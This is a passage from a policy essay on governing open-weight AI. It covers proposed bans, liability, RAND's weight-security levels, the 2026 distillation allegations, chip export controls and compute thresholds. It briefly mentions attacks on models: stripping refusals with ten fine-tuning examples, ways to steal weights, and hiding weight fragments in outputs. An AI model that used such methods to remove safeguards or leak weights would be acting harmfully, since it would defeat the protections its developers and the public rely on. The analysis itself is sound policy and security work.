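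Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether a government could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. What a ban would look like depends a good deal on which acts it forbids. A ban on distribution requires checks at a modest number of sites, and a ban on hosting also requires checks at cloud companies. A ban on private use, the strictest version, would require the authorities to find out what is on people's own computers.

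JP Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, a think tank, raises harder cases for a ban on Chinese models. An American company might run one on its own servers, an American start-up might improve one, or somebody might host an altered version in Europe. A ban on every descendant would forbid models that nobody has shown to be dangerous, but a ban on only the original file would be easy to evade. A ban based on what a model can do, like MacCarthy's, would work somewhat better because an altered version could be tested again. But somebody would have to pay for the test, and most people who upload altered models are not companies with a safety budget.

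The United States also has no legal tools for regulating published weights, according to Cheung and Wang (2026) in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*. By mid-October, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou, Washington had imposed no general ban and was relying instead on measures such as excluding Chinese models from government purchases. That exclusion does not forbid anyone else to use the models.

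### A bank, a small company and a criminal

A bank would almost certainly obey a ban on hosting or using unapproved models, since it could lose far more than it would gain from using one. It would also have reason to complain, since it may want a model on its own premises so that customers' records never go to an outside host. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists sensitive data analysis, regulated work and authorised security testing among the legitimate uses of open models. The bank would not much mind which model it used, as long as it could still download at least one good approved model. Since a bank was unlikely to misuse the model anyway, its compliance is evidence that the ban is enforceable, but not that it makes anyone safer.

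The ban would hurt small companies more. MacCarthy notes that American start-ups widely use Chinese open-weight models, and that businesses can more easily adapt a model to a specialised job when its weights are open. In a survey of founders in the network of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, nearly half of respondents said their products used open-weight models. Y Combinator and 178 other signatories cited the survey in a July letter, in which they called denying access a "tax on intelligence". They have an obvious interest in saying so, and the survey does not show how many could easily switch to an American model. Still, most of the models Hedlin lists as the most capable open ones are Chinese, so a firm that lost them might have to accept a worse model or pay for a closed service.

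Most small companies would probably comply too, if only because their usual cloud provider had removed the model and their customers' lawyers were asking questions. A few would secretly download it from abroad. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* adds that bans invite retaliation, and compares this ban to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which raised prices for American buyers. Banning only models that had failed a test for dangerous abilities would cause much less of this damage than banning all Chinese models.

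A US ban on an open-weight model would least affect determined criminals, the people it is meant to stop. They could keep a copy they had already downloaded, or look for one on another site or on a server in a country that ignores American law. Once they have a copy, the ban hardly matters if the model runs on a laptop. If it needs dozens of specialised chips, they have to buy the chips, steal access to them or trust an offshore host, and each of these costs money and may attract attention. An offshore service with many criminal customers would also tempt the police to break into it, as French and Dutch officers did with EncroChat.

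How much a ban on hosts would hinder criminals depends on what they want to do. A gang that sends millions of fraudulent messages needs a model running all day, so losing a server costs it money and forces it to find another. A person who wants help with one weapon may need the model for only a few weeks, so the ban might never affect them.

### Punishing harmful use

Schnapper-Casteras argues that regulators and prosecutors should focus on "conduct, not code". Laws against fraud, hacking and making weapons apply to the person who commits the act, whichever model that person used. These laws do not need to be updated for each new release, and they still apply after a model's weights are downloaded.

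Open weights take away some of the evidence available to investigators. When a suspect has used a hosted model, police with the proper legal authority can ask the host for its logs. A suspect who ran the model on their own computer may have kept no logs or deleted them. Investigators still have the victim's computer, payment records and the suspect's devices, as they did before AI. That is often enough in fraud cases, which tend to leave a trail of payments, but it may not be enough against hackers in a country that will not extradite them.

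Punishment also comes after the harm. A court can order a swindler to repay a victim, and the prospect of prison deters some people who have something to lose. Neither helps much if someone releases a pathogen. Amodei's fear about biology is mainly about this kind of harm, where the defence would take years to arrive. In such cases, a law on use helps mainly when it covers preparation, so that police can act before an attack, which again depends on somebody noticing the preparation.

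Companies could be liable for harm they caused without intending to, but open weights make that liability hard to divide because one company trains the model, another distributes it and a third builds a product around it. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* sensibly proposes that people should answer for the choices they controlled. The original developer chose how to train and test the model and whether to publish it. The company that built the product chose which data and tools to connect and whether a person had to approve the model's actions.

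Under that rule, a developer might be liable for publishing a model without checking what a competent attacker could turn it into, now that OpenAI has shown how to check, but it would not be liable for every crime committed with the model. That would give developers a reason to do expensive testing that nobody currently requires. The threat of liability works best on companies with assets that a court can seize. A volunteer who strips the safeguards from a model and uploads it under a false name has little to fear from a lawsuit, and a foreign developer with no business in the country has only slightly more.

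Licence terms are even easier to ignore, as in the alleged Chinese military use of Meta's models. The European Union has partly adapted to this in its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025. Özcan and colleagues note that the code recognises that developers will struggle to monitor open-weight models after release. It emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and telling downstream users about the risks. A written warning will not stop a criminal, but it makes it harder for a company that built a careless product on the model to argue later that it didn't know about the risks.

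## Protecting unreleased weights from theft and copying

A host can control how a model is used only while nobody else has the weights. A thief who copies them can run the model on private machines, just as if the developer had published it, and the developer can't get the copy back. Weight security is the effort to prevent such theft, both for models that a developer hosts and for those it has not released at all.

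RAND (2024) concentrates on weights because they contain the result of everything a developer has spent on data, research and computing. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who has the weights can produce a thousand tokens for less than half a cent. Weights are also easier to guard than most of a laboratory's secrets. The file is huge, and few people who work with a model need to read all of it, whereas an engineer can memorize the model's design and leave with it.

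### RAND's five security levels

RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. Some are routine, such as guessing passwords or attacking outdated software. Others include bribing an employee and picking up the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off. One $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

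The researchers then defined five security levels based on which attackers a system should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, limits on who can open sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stay on servers and off laptops, outside experts test the defences |
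| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stay on a completely isolated network, except those in use for customers |

The step to SL3 matters because SL2 does not cover a company's own employees, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level. At SL4 a company can no longer rely on ordinary software to enforce its rules. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing, which protects the weights even while a chip is using them, but it was not ready for everyday use in 2024. RAND wrote that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

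The experts agreed much less about the top two levels than about the bottom two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about limiting the rate at which data leaves. Some considered this extremely useful, while others considered it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

Limiting how fast data can leave the hardware around a model gives more protection when the weights file is large. Suppose the limit is one megabyte a second, which is enough for more than 150,000 words of text. A thief who managed to use all of that capacity would need 32 days to extract a file the size of Kimi K3, but only two hours to extract a model with 7 billion weights at one byte each. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) recommends such limits because they work even if nobody notices the attempt, but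 requires other controls where the model is not much larger than the outputs that have to leave. A thief could also hide pieces of the weights among ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the model's outputs for this, aiming to make a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

### What developers have reached

Companies rarely publish enough for outsiders to place them on RAND's scale. The best public estimate comes from Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a group of about 40 people from across the industry working to make SL5 possible. Her personal estimate from May 2025, given in *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), was that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4. She noted that no company had stated its level publicly.

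In May 2025 Anthropic announced security measures for Claude Opus 4 designed to stop criminal groups but not the most capable states. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that some developers have committed to stopping crime syndicates and insiders (roughly SL3), while others have made no public security commitments. It adds that closing the remaining gaps would take substantial investment, and that securing facilities and the hardware supply would probably take years. Developers also lack the classified intelligence about attackers that governments have.

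If these accounts are right, a leading developer in 2025 could reasonably hope to stop a criminal gang from stealing its weights, but not a capable state that had made the theft a priority.

### How theft differs from publication

When a developer publishes weights, researchers, hospitals and small companies download them, and so do criminals. A theft gives the weights to one group, which is willing to break the law and good at breaking into computers. The developer and everyone else then face some of the most dangerous users without the benefits of open release, such as outside research on the model's flaws.

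A stolen model may not spread further. A government that steals one has good reason to keep it secret, since sharing it would give away the advantage and might reveal the theft. A criminal group might sell it or post it online. A government's copy can also leak, as an NSA tool for attacking Windows did in 2017.

The developer may also never find out about a theft. RAND reports that most advanced hacking operations go undiscovered for years, and many of its national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The lack of any confirmed theft of weights up to December 2025 is therefore weak evidence that none had happened. A government unaware of a theft will also keep relying on the developer's monitoring, which doesn't cover the stolen copy.

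The known losses were leaks by people who already had access. In early 2023, someone posted Meta's first Llama model online soon after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. A company that lets customers run its model on their own servers depends on their security as well as its own.

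### Distillation as a leak

Distillation can copy part of what a model can do without access to its weights. A company sends a strong model (the teacher) many questions and trains its own model (the student) on the answers. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are the most useful. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but most forbid competitors from distilling them.

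RAND lists distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, among its 38 ways to steal weights, although it produces only an imitation of the original model. The company doing it needs a reasonably good model to start with and the computing power to train it. It also has to send the developer an enormous number of requests, which the developer may notice. But the developer can no more recall saved answers than a stolen file, and keeping the weights closed gives no protection against distillation because the service exists to answer questions.

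Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, argues that distillation is "a failure of API security" and no reason to restrict open weights. The abilities do leak through the API, but this argument leaves out what happens if the student model's developer then publishes its weights. Everyone would then have access to abilities that the original developer had chosen to keep on its own servers, probably without the original safeguards.

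### The allegations of 2026

American complaints about distillation go back at least to the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, when OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking its models' hidden reasoning, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Anthropic made much more specific allegations in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, posted on 23 February 2026. It accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not sell in China. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

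Anthropic said it identified the companies through internet addresses and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These details are specific enough to be persuasive, but Anthropic described the records without publishing them, and it competes with the companies it accused.

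The US government soon made similar accusations. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that a White House memo made that charge in April. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that in July, days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop the model.

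On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the companies Anthropic had named, and said all six had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and said it had made their models significantly quicker and cheaper to develop.

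Some details in the advisory are hard to follow. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, long after the original R1. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released during 2025. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot used, even though OpenAI had published its weights for anyone to download. These oddities are a reason not to treat every item in the lists as established, though they don't disprove the main accusation.

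After Kratsios's statement, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* reports that in September a foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, credited Chinese AI to the country's self-reliance and told Washington to stop its "smears". The six companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. The Chinese government's replies did not address details such as the Moonshot staff profiles.

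### How much ability distillation passes on

The number of exchanges measures how much text a company took, not how much its model improved. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) offers a guess, based on patchy evidence, that distillation lets a company match a leading model's broad abilities with several times less computing, though probably not ten times less. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.AI combined, so if this guess is right, distillation would narrow the gap but not close it.

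Distillation does not take much text. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek R1, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have got 100 billion from Claude, or about 7,700 for each of its 13 million exchanges. At the same length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to little more than 1 billion tokens. Judging by Anthropic's figures, MiniMax seems to have made a serious effort and DeepSeek a much smaller one.

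How much survives depends on the size of the student and on the subject. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models, with these results on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA, a multiple-choice test of advanced science:

| Model | Parameters in use at once | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Large student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
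| Medium student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Small student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model kept most of its teacher's mathematical ability, but on the science questions it scored little better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may also do better on well-known tests than in general use.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, thinks distillation is becoming less important. His *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* explains that it mainly helps soon after pretraining, when developers train the model on about a million worked examples. This is why some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude. Developers then improve the model through long periods of trial and error, which account for a growing share of its final performance. Lambert also notes that the strongest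 model is often not the best one to distill from.

The US agencies say Moonshot extracted significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, while Lambert thinks Fable 5 came too late to have had much effect. Both could be right if Moonshot collected the data but gained little from it. The only clear test would be to train Kimi K3 both with and without the extracted data, which only Moonshot could do.

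Developers can make distillation less rewarding. The agencies advise them to watch for suspicious patterns of use, share information and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Honest customers wrongly suspected of distillation would also receive altered answers. Offering the best model only to selected customers would be more effective, but it would deny everyone else access to that model.

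### When guarding a model stops being worthwhile

RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once its weights are public. The value of guarding another, unreleased model depends on what it can do that the public one can't. A spammer gains almost nothing by stealing a leading model, because open-weight models already write good spam. A hacker would gain more. At the success rates in the July tests, an attacker using Kimi K3 would need ten attempts on average to break into the simulated network, while an attacker with a stolen copy of one of the strongest closed models would need only one or two. Each failed attempt gives the defenders another chance to notice the attack.

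Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones across many abilities since January 2026. Someone who stole a closed model on the day of its release would therefore be about four months ahead of people using open weights, and someone who stole it during testing would be further ahead. That lead may be shrinking, because SemiAnalysis calculates that open models have caught up in half the time with each new generation as with the one before. However, SemiAnalysis measures from the first closed model of each generation, while Epoch AI compares the best models of each kind over time.

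Thiergart gives the risk of sabotage as another reason to keep guarding models after rivals have caught up. Once AI systems do much of AI research, a country that damaged a competitor's model or training data at the right moment might put that competitor permanently behind. This risk is a reason to protect a laboratory's computers, but it has little to do with keeping the weights secret.

### Is a delay of months worth its cost?

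Muffett expects efforts to guard weights to end the same way as efforts to guard Unix source code. Muffett accepts that RAND's recommendations are good practice for data such as a company's personnel records, but calls them "utterly useless in the real world" for leading AI models, and advises developers to give their work away and stay ahead by improving it faster than anyone else. As evidence, Muffett notes that less than two years after the first leak of a large company's model, people were running models with 671 billion parameters on $1,500 computers.

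But nobody had to steal those models, because DeepSeek had published one of that size. The example shows that a rival can overtake a secret model, not that security can't prevent theft. AT&T's difficulties with Unix also came partly from giving the source code to universities, which is closer to letting customers install a model than to hosting it on the developer's own servers. Even so, by Muffett's dates, about 20 years passed before Linux became a credible replacement.

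A delay of four months is much less than that, and its value depends on how people use it. If software companies can use a guarded model to find flaws, as Mozilla did with Firefox, they can fix many of them before open-weight models can find them. Defenders without access to the model gain very little from the delay. Four months would also do little against an engineered virus if, as Amodei fears, a defence takes years to produce.

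The burden on developers rises steeply with the level of security. SL3 mostly requires careful practice, and seems easy to justify for a file that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make. SL5 would require developers to rethink how they build data centres, and Thiergart warns that dividing up information the way secret government programmes do would slow research too much. But a secure data centre protects every model a developer later keeps there, so its cost has to be weighed against a series of four-month leads rather than one.

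### After a theft

A single theft permanently ends the developer's control over that model, but the next model will have new weights that the thief doesn't have. This makes weight security less fragile than the comparison with publishing suggests. A developer that discovers a break-in can fix the vulnerability before it trains a successor, and a government can still regulate that successor. But an undetected intruder may be able to take the next model too.

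The thief will also have learned something about how to build a successor. RAND notes that an attacker may be able to work out a model's design from the structure of its weights. Training methods are even harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that people can share some of it in a brief conversation. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. A rival with this knowledge still has to pay for the computing to train its own model.

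## Limits on computing power

Leading AI models are trained on specialised chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that chips are easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models because they are physical objects. A large training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of electricity. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, and inspectors can count them and calculate how much work they can do. Very few companies can make these chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns.

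Sastry and colleagues describe many ways governments could use computing power to govern AI. Some are simple, such as an international register of chips. Others would change the hardware, for example by slowing the links between chips so that each one works normally but nobody can join thousands into a training cluster. Several of these ideas still need fundamental research. Governments have so far concentrated on export limits, checks on who rents chips and where the chips are, and duties for developers whose training runs exceed a set number of operations.

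### Export limits on chips

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) explains that the rules defined a restricted chip by its total processing power and by how fast it exchanges data with other chips. In its last week in office, the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world through the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security. Trusted allies would get chips easily, most other countries would get a quota, and countries of concern would get none. The Trump administration announced within four months that it would rescind the framework.

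Chip sales to China then became easier. In December 2025 the administration allowed approved Chinese customers to buy Nvidia's H200, a high-end chip, in return for a share of the revenue. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that officials would refuse a licence for such chips with case-by-case review.

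From December 2025 to May 2026, the bureau approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records are labelled "Approved, not shipped", so they do not show how many chips arrived. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under these licences, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

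By early December 2026 Congress was close to tightening the rules again. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would impose a ban of at least 18 months on sales to China of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell, which is one generation ahead of the H200. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines and give allied countries 150 days to adopt similar rules. The bills were not yet law, but they had a good chance of passing because, as Faisal notes, Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

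### Who rents a chip, and where it is

A Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) clarified in guidance that exporters need a licence to supply chips to a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent, wherever the chips are going. The requirement covers a Chinese company buying chips through a foreign subsidiary, but not one renting them from an independent data centre.

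A further rule covers rented computing power and took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that it restricts exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Iran and Russia. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must find out who their customers are and who owns or controls them. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) adds that exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the commerce secretary sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will pass them on. A company could stay below "significant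 volumes" at each of several data centres, so much of the rule's effect will depend on how well the data centres check their customers.

Some people also want chips to transmit their location. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare AI chips to uranium and argue that governments should know reliably where high-end chips are, chiefly to keep them from terrorists and small hostile states. The third bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sold abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the draft's options as inspections, company statements, or signals from the chip.

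The strictest option is to time a signal to the chip and back. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a reply that only it can sign. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply reaches the server within a millisecond, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer.

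In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, says the company's representatives told him privately that it could meet the requirements. Nvidia publicly moved partway toward that position on 30 November, when it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets them prove where each chip is. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips and supplies records for government audits.

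Location verification is so far one company's condition of sale, and Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia has given no start date. The same article cites an estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai but not always from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru across the strait. Location checks also can't show whether a Chinese company is renting a chip in Singapore, so customer checks are needed too.

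### Training thresholds and fine-tuning

A training threshold places duties on the developer of any model whose training took more than a set number of operations. Developers know roughly how many operations they will use before training starts, whereas nobody can test the model's abilities until later. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10²⁶ for reporting to the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California used the same figure in a law it adopted that September. The European Union presumes systemic risk starting at 10²⁵, and Gomes notes that the European Commission treats 10²³ as a sign that a model counts as general-purpose. None of these rules made developers ask for permission before training.

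A standard rule of thumb estimates the computing that a training run takes:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Active parameters are the weights a model uses to process each token. In many large models, they are only a small part of the total. Processing a token takes about two operations per active weight (a multiplication and an addition), and training takes about four more to work out how to adjust that weight.

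Suppose a developer trains a model with 50 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold. The developer publishes the weights, and somebody fine-tunes them on another 1 billion tokens. The fine-tuning takes 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁹ = 3 × 10²⁰ operations, which is 30,000 times less. The times below assume 400 trillion useful operations a second from each chip, roughly what developers get from an Nvidia H100:

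| | Original training | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 30 trillion | 1 billion |
| Operations | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Share of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold | 90% | 0.003% |
| Time on 10,000 chips | 26 days | 75 seconds |
| Time on 64 chips | 11 years | 3 hours 15 minutes |

A threshold on training compute can therefore cover the next large model, but it misses nearly all changes to one that is already public. Some dangerous changes also need far fewer than a billion tokens. Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues weakened a model's refusals with ten training examples for less than 20 cents. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, and removing safeguards takes too little computing power to count.

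Lowering the threshold would not solve this. A threshold low enough to cover an afternoon's work on 64 chips would apply to thousands of universities and small companies, most of them doing nothing dangerous, and would still miss the ten examples. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing from such rules, partly because monitoring it would intrude on privacy.

### Loading a model and running it at scale

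Large models also need hardware after training. A model with 2 trillion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Loading it requires at least six advanced chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. The model needs somewhat more memory to work on long documents or serve several people at once.

Six chips fit in a single server and draw a few kilowatts of electricity. Such a server is too expensive for most individuals, but not for a company, a university or a rich criminal group. The seller may know who bought the server, and a cloud company will know who is renting one, but nobody will notice it from outside the building.

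A large service is much easier to notice. Generating a token takes about two operations per active weight, so a model with 50 billion active parameters needs about 10¹¹ operations per token. A service that generates a trillion tokens a day would need 10²³ operations a day. Chips usually work less efficiently when running a model than when training one. If each chip performed 100 trillion useful operations a second, the service would need about 12,000 chips, which would fill a large part of a data centre and use as much electricity as a small town.

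These limits do not apply to small models. A model with 7 billion parameters at 4 bits each needs 3.5 gigabytes of memory, which an ordinary laptop has. Gomes cites Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, released in February 2026 with small versions, compressed files and official instructions for running them at home. Hundreds of millions of people already own suitable hardware, and no government could license or track all of it without tracking personal computers in general.

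### More efficient training and smaller models

The amount of computing that a given ability requires keeps falling, so a fixed limit gradually covers less. Estimates of the speed vary. Woodward and Rogoyski's figure, a halving every eight months, is equivalent to a gain of about 2.8 times a year. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, mentions gains of about 400 per cent a year, which taken literally means five times. The difference matters after a few years. Starting from a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train, the two rates give these figures for matching it later:

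| Years later | Halving every eight months | Five times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 4.4 × 10²³ | 8 × 10²² |

At the faster rate, a developer could match the model after three years using less computation than the Commission's lowest indicative figure, 10²³. Ball mentions this rate only in passing and gives no measurement to support it, so the right-hand column is best read as a fast case.

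At least one important model was already below the EU's main threshold. Many people concluded from DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 that China had nearly caught up. DeepSeek reported training V3, R1's base model, on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion active parameters. By the rule of thumb, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold.

The cost of running a model of a given ability has fallen even faster than the cost of training one. Gomes cites Stanford University's finding that the price of using a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Part of the reason is that small models can now do what only large ones could before. OpenAI said the smaller of its gpt-oss models, which runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, performs about as well on common tests as o3-mini, a closed model from January 2025.

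Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes from such gains that AI has outgrown hardware-based policy. It cites DeepSeek as a company that adapted to a chip shortage by managing memory better and using synthetic data.

This argument is persuasive if the aim is to stop anyone from ever reaching a particular ability. It is weaker if the aim is to keep one country behind another, because the country with more chips can use the better methods too. If every developer learns to train five times as efficiently, a developer with ten times as many chips as a rival can still do ten times as much training. Chip limits can therefore preserve a country's lead long after they have stopped keeping older abilities out of its rivals' reach.

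### Training spread over many sites

A government looking for a secret training run would normally look for a large data centre. Developers have long assumed they needed one, because chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than ordinary internet connections can carry fast enough. Newer methods reduce this traffic by having each site train its own copy of the model for a while. The sites then combine what their copies have learned and start again from the result.

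In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect used this method to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens with computers on three continents. By the rule of thumb, that took 6 × 10²² operations, 150 times less than the example above. The run showed that the method works at this scale, but a developer that wanted to hide a leading model would have to coordinate far more chips, buy them without attracting attention, and keep everyone involved quiet.

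Open weights let smaller projects achieve more with limited computing power. To make INTELLECT-2, released in May 2025, Prime Intellect took an open-weight model that Alibaba had trained and improved it by trial and error on scattered computers. People who start with a capable model need not repeat the part of training that needs the most computing.

Large companies also split training between data centres, usually because no single site has enough electricity. This makes it harder to estimate the size of a training run from one building, but it is less of a problem if the threshold applies to the company, which knows the total and can be required to report it.

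### Smuggled chips and Chinese chips

According to Gomes, the US Justice Department announced in December 2025 that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips. Working together at the speed assumed earlier, they could finish the example training run in about seven weeks. Most smuggled chips probably end up scattered among many buyers, but a single network can supply enough to train a serious model.

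In a larger case, in March 2026, the department charged three people with illegally moving American servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), an article by the Russian state news agency Sputnik that relays an NBC report. These are charges rather than convictions, but Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang also acknowledged at the Senate hearing on 3 December that people are smuggling computers with the company's chips into China. The known cases are only a minimum, because nobody has counted the smugglers who were never caught.

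The US government has chosen to relax the limit by approving chips for China, and this may matter more than smuggling. Even if the whole $2.5 billion had been spent on chips at $30,000 each, it would have bought about 83,000, less than a tenth of the number the government approved in six months.

China can also make its own AI chips. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would produce no more than 200,000 that year, and Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026. Huawei's chips are slower than Nvidia's best, so it takes more of them to do the same work. But restrictions on buying foreign chips give China much more reason to build this industry. Sastry and colleagues list this incentive among the risks of controlling chips, along with smuggling and the use of large numbers of weaker chips.

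American encryption controls encouraged foreign competitors in the same way. But a chip industry takes far longer to build than an encryption program, especially if the country cannot buy the best chipmaking machines. The MATCH Act is meant to prevent such purchases, and would also restrict servicing. It could cost ASML a good deal, since the company expects about 20 per cent of its revenue this year to come from China.

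According to Epoch AI figures cited by Gomes, the United States still had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in 2025, and China had about 15 per cent. Export limits cannot explain the whole gap, because American companies also spent far more. But leaks in those limits had evidently not closed it.

### Is computing power a good measure of danger?

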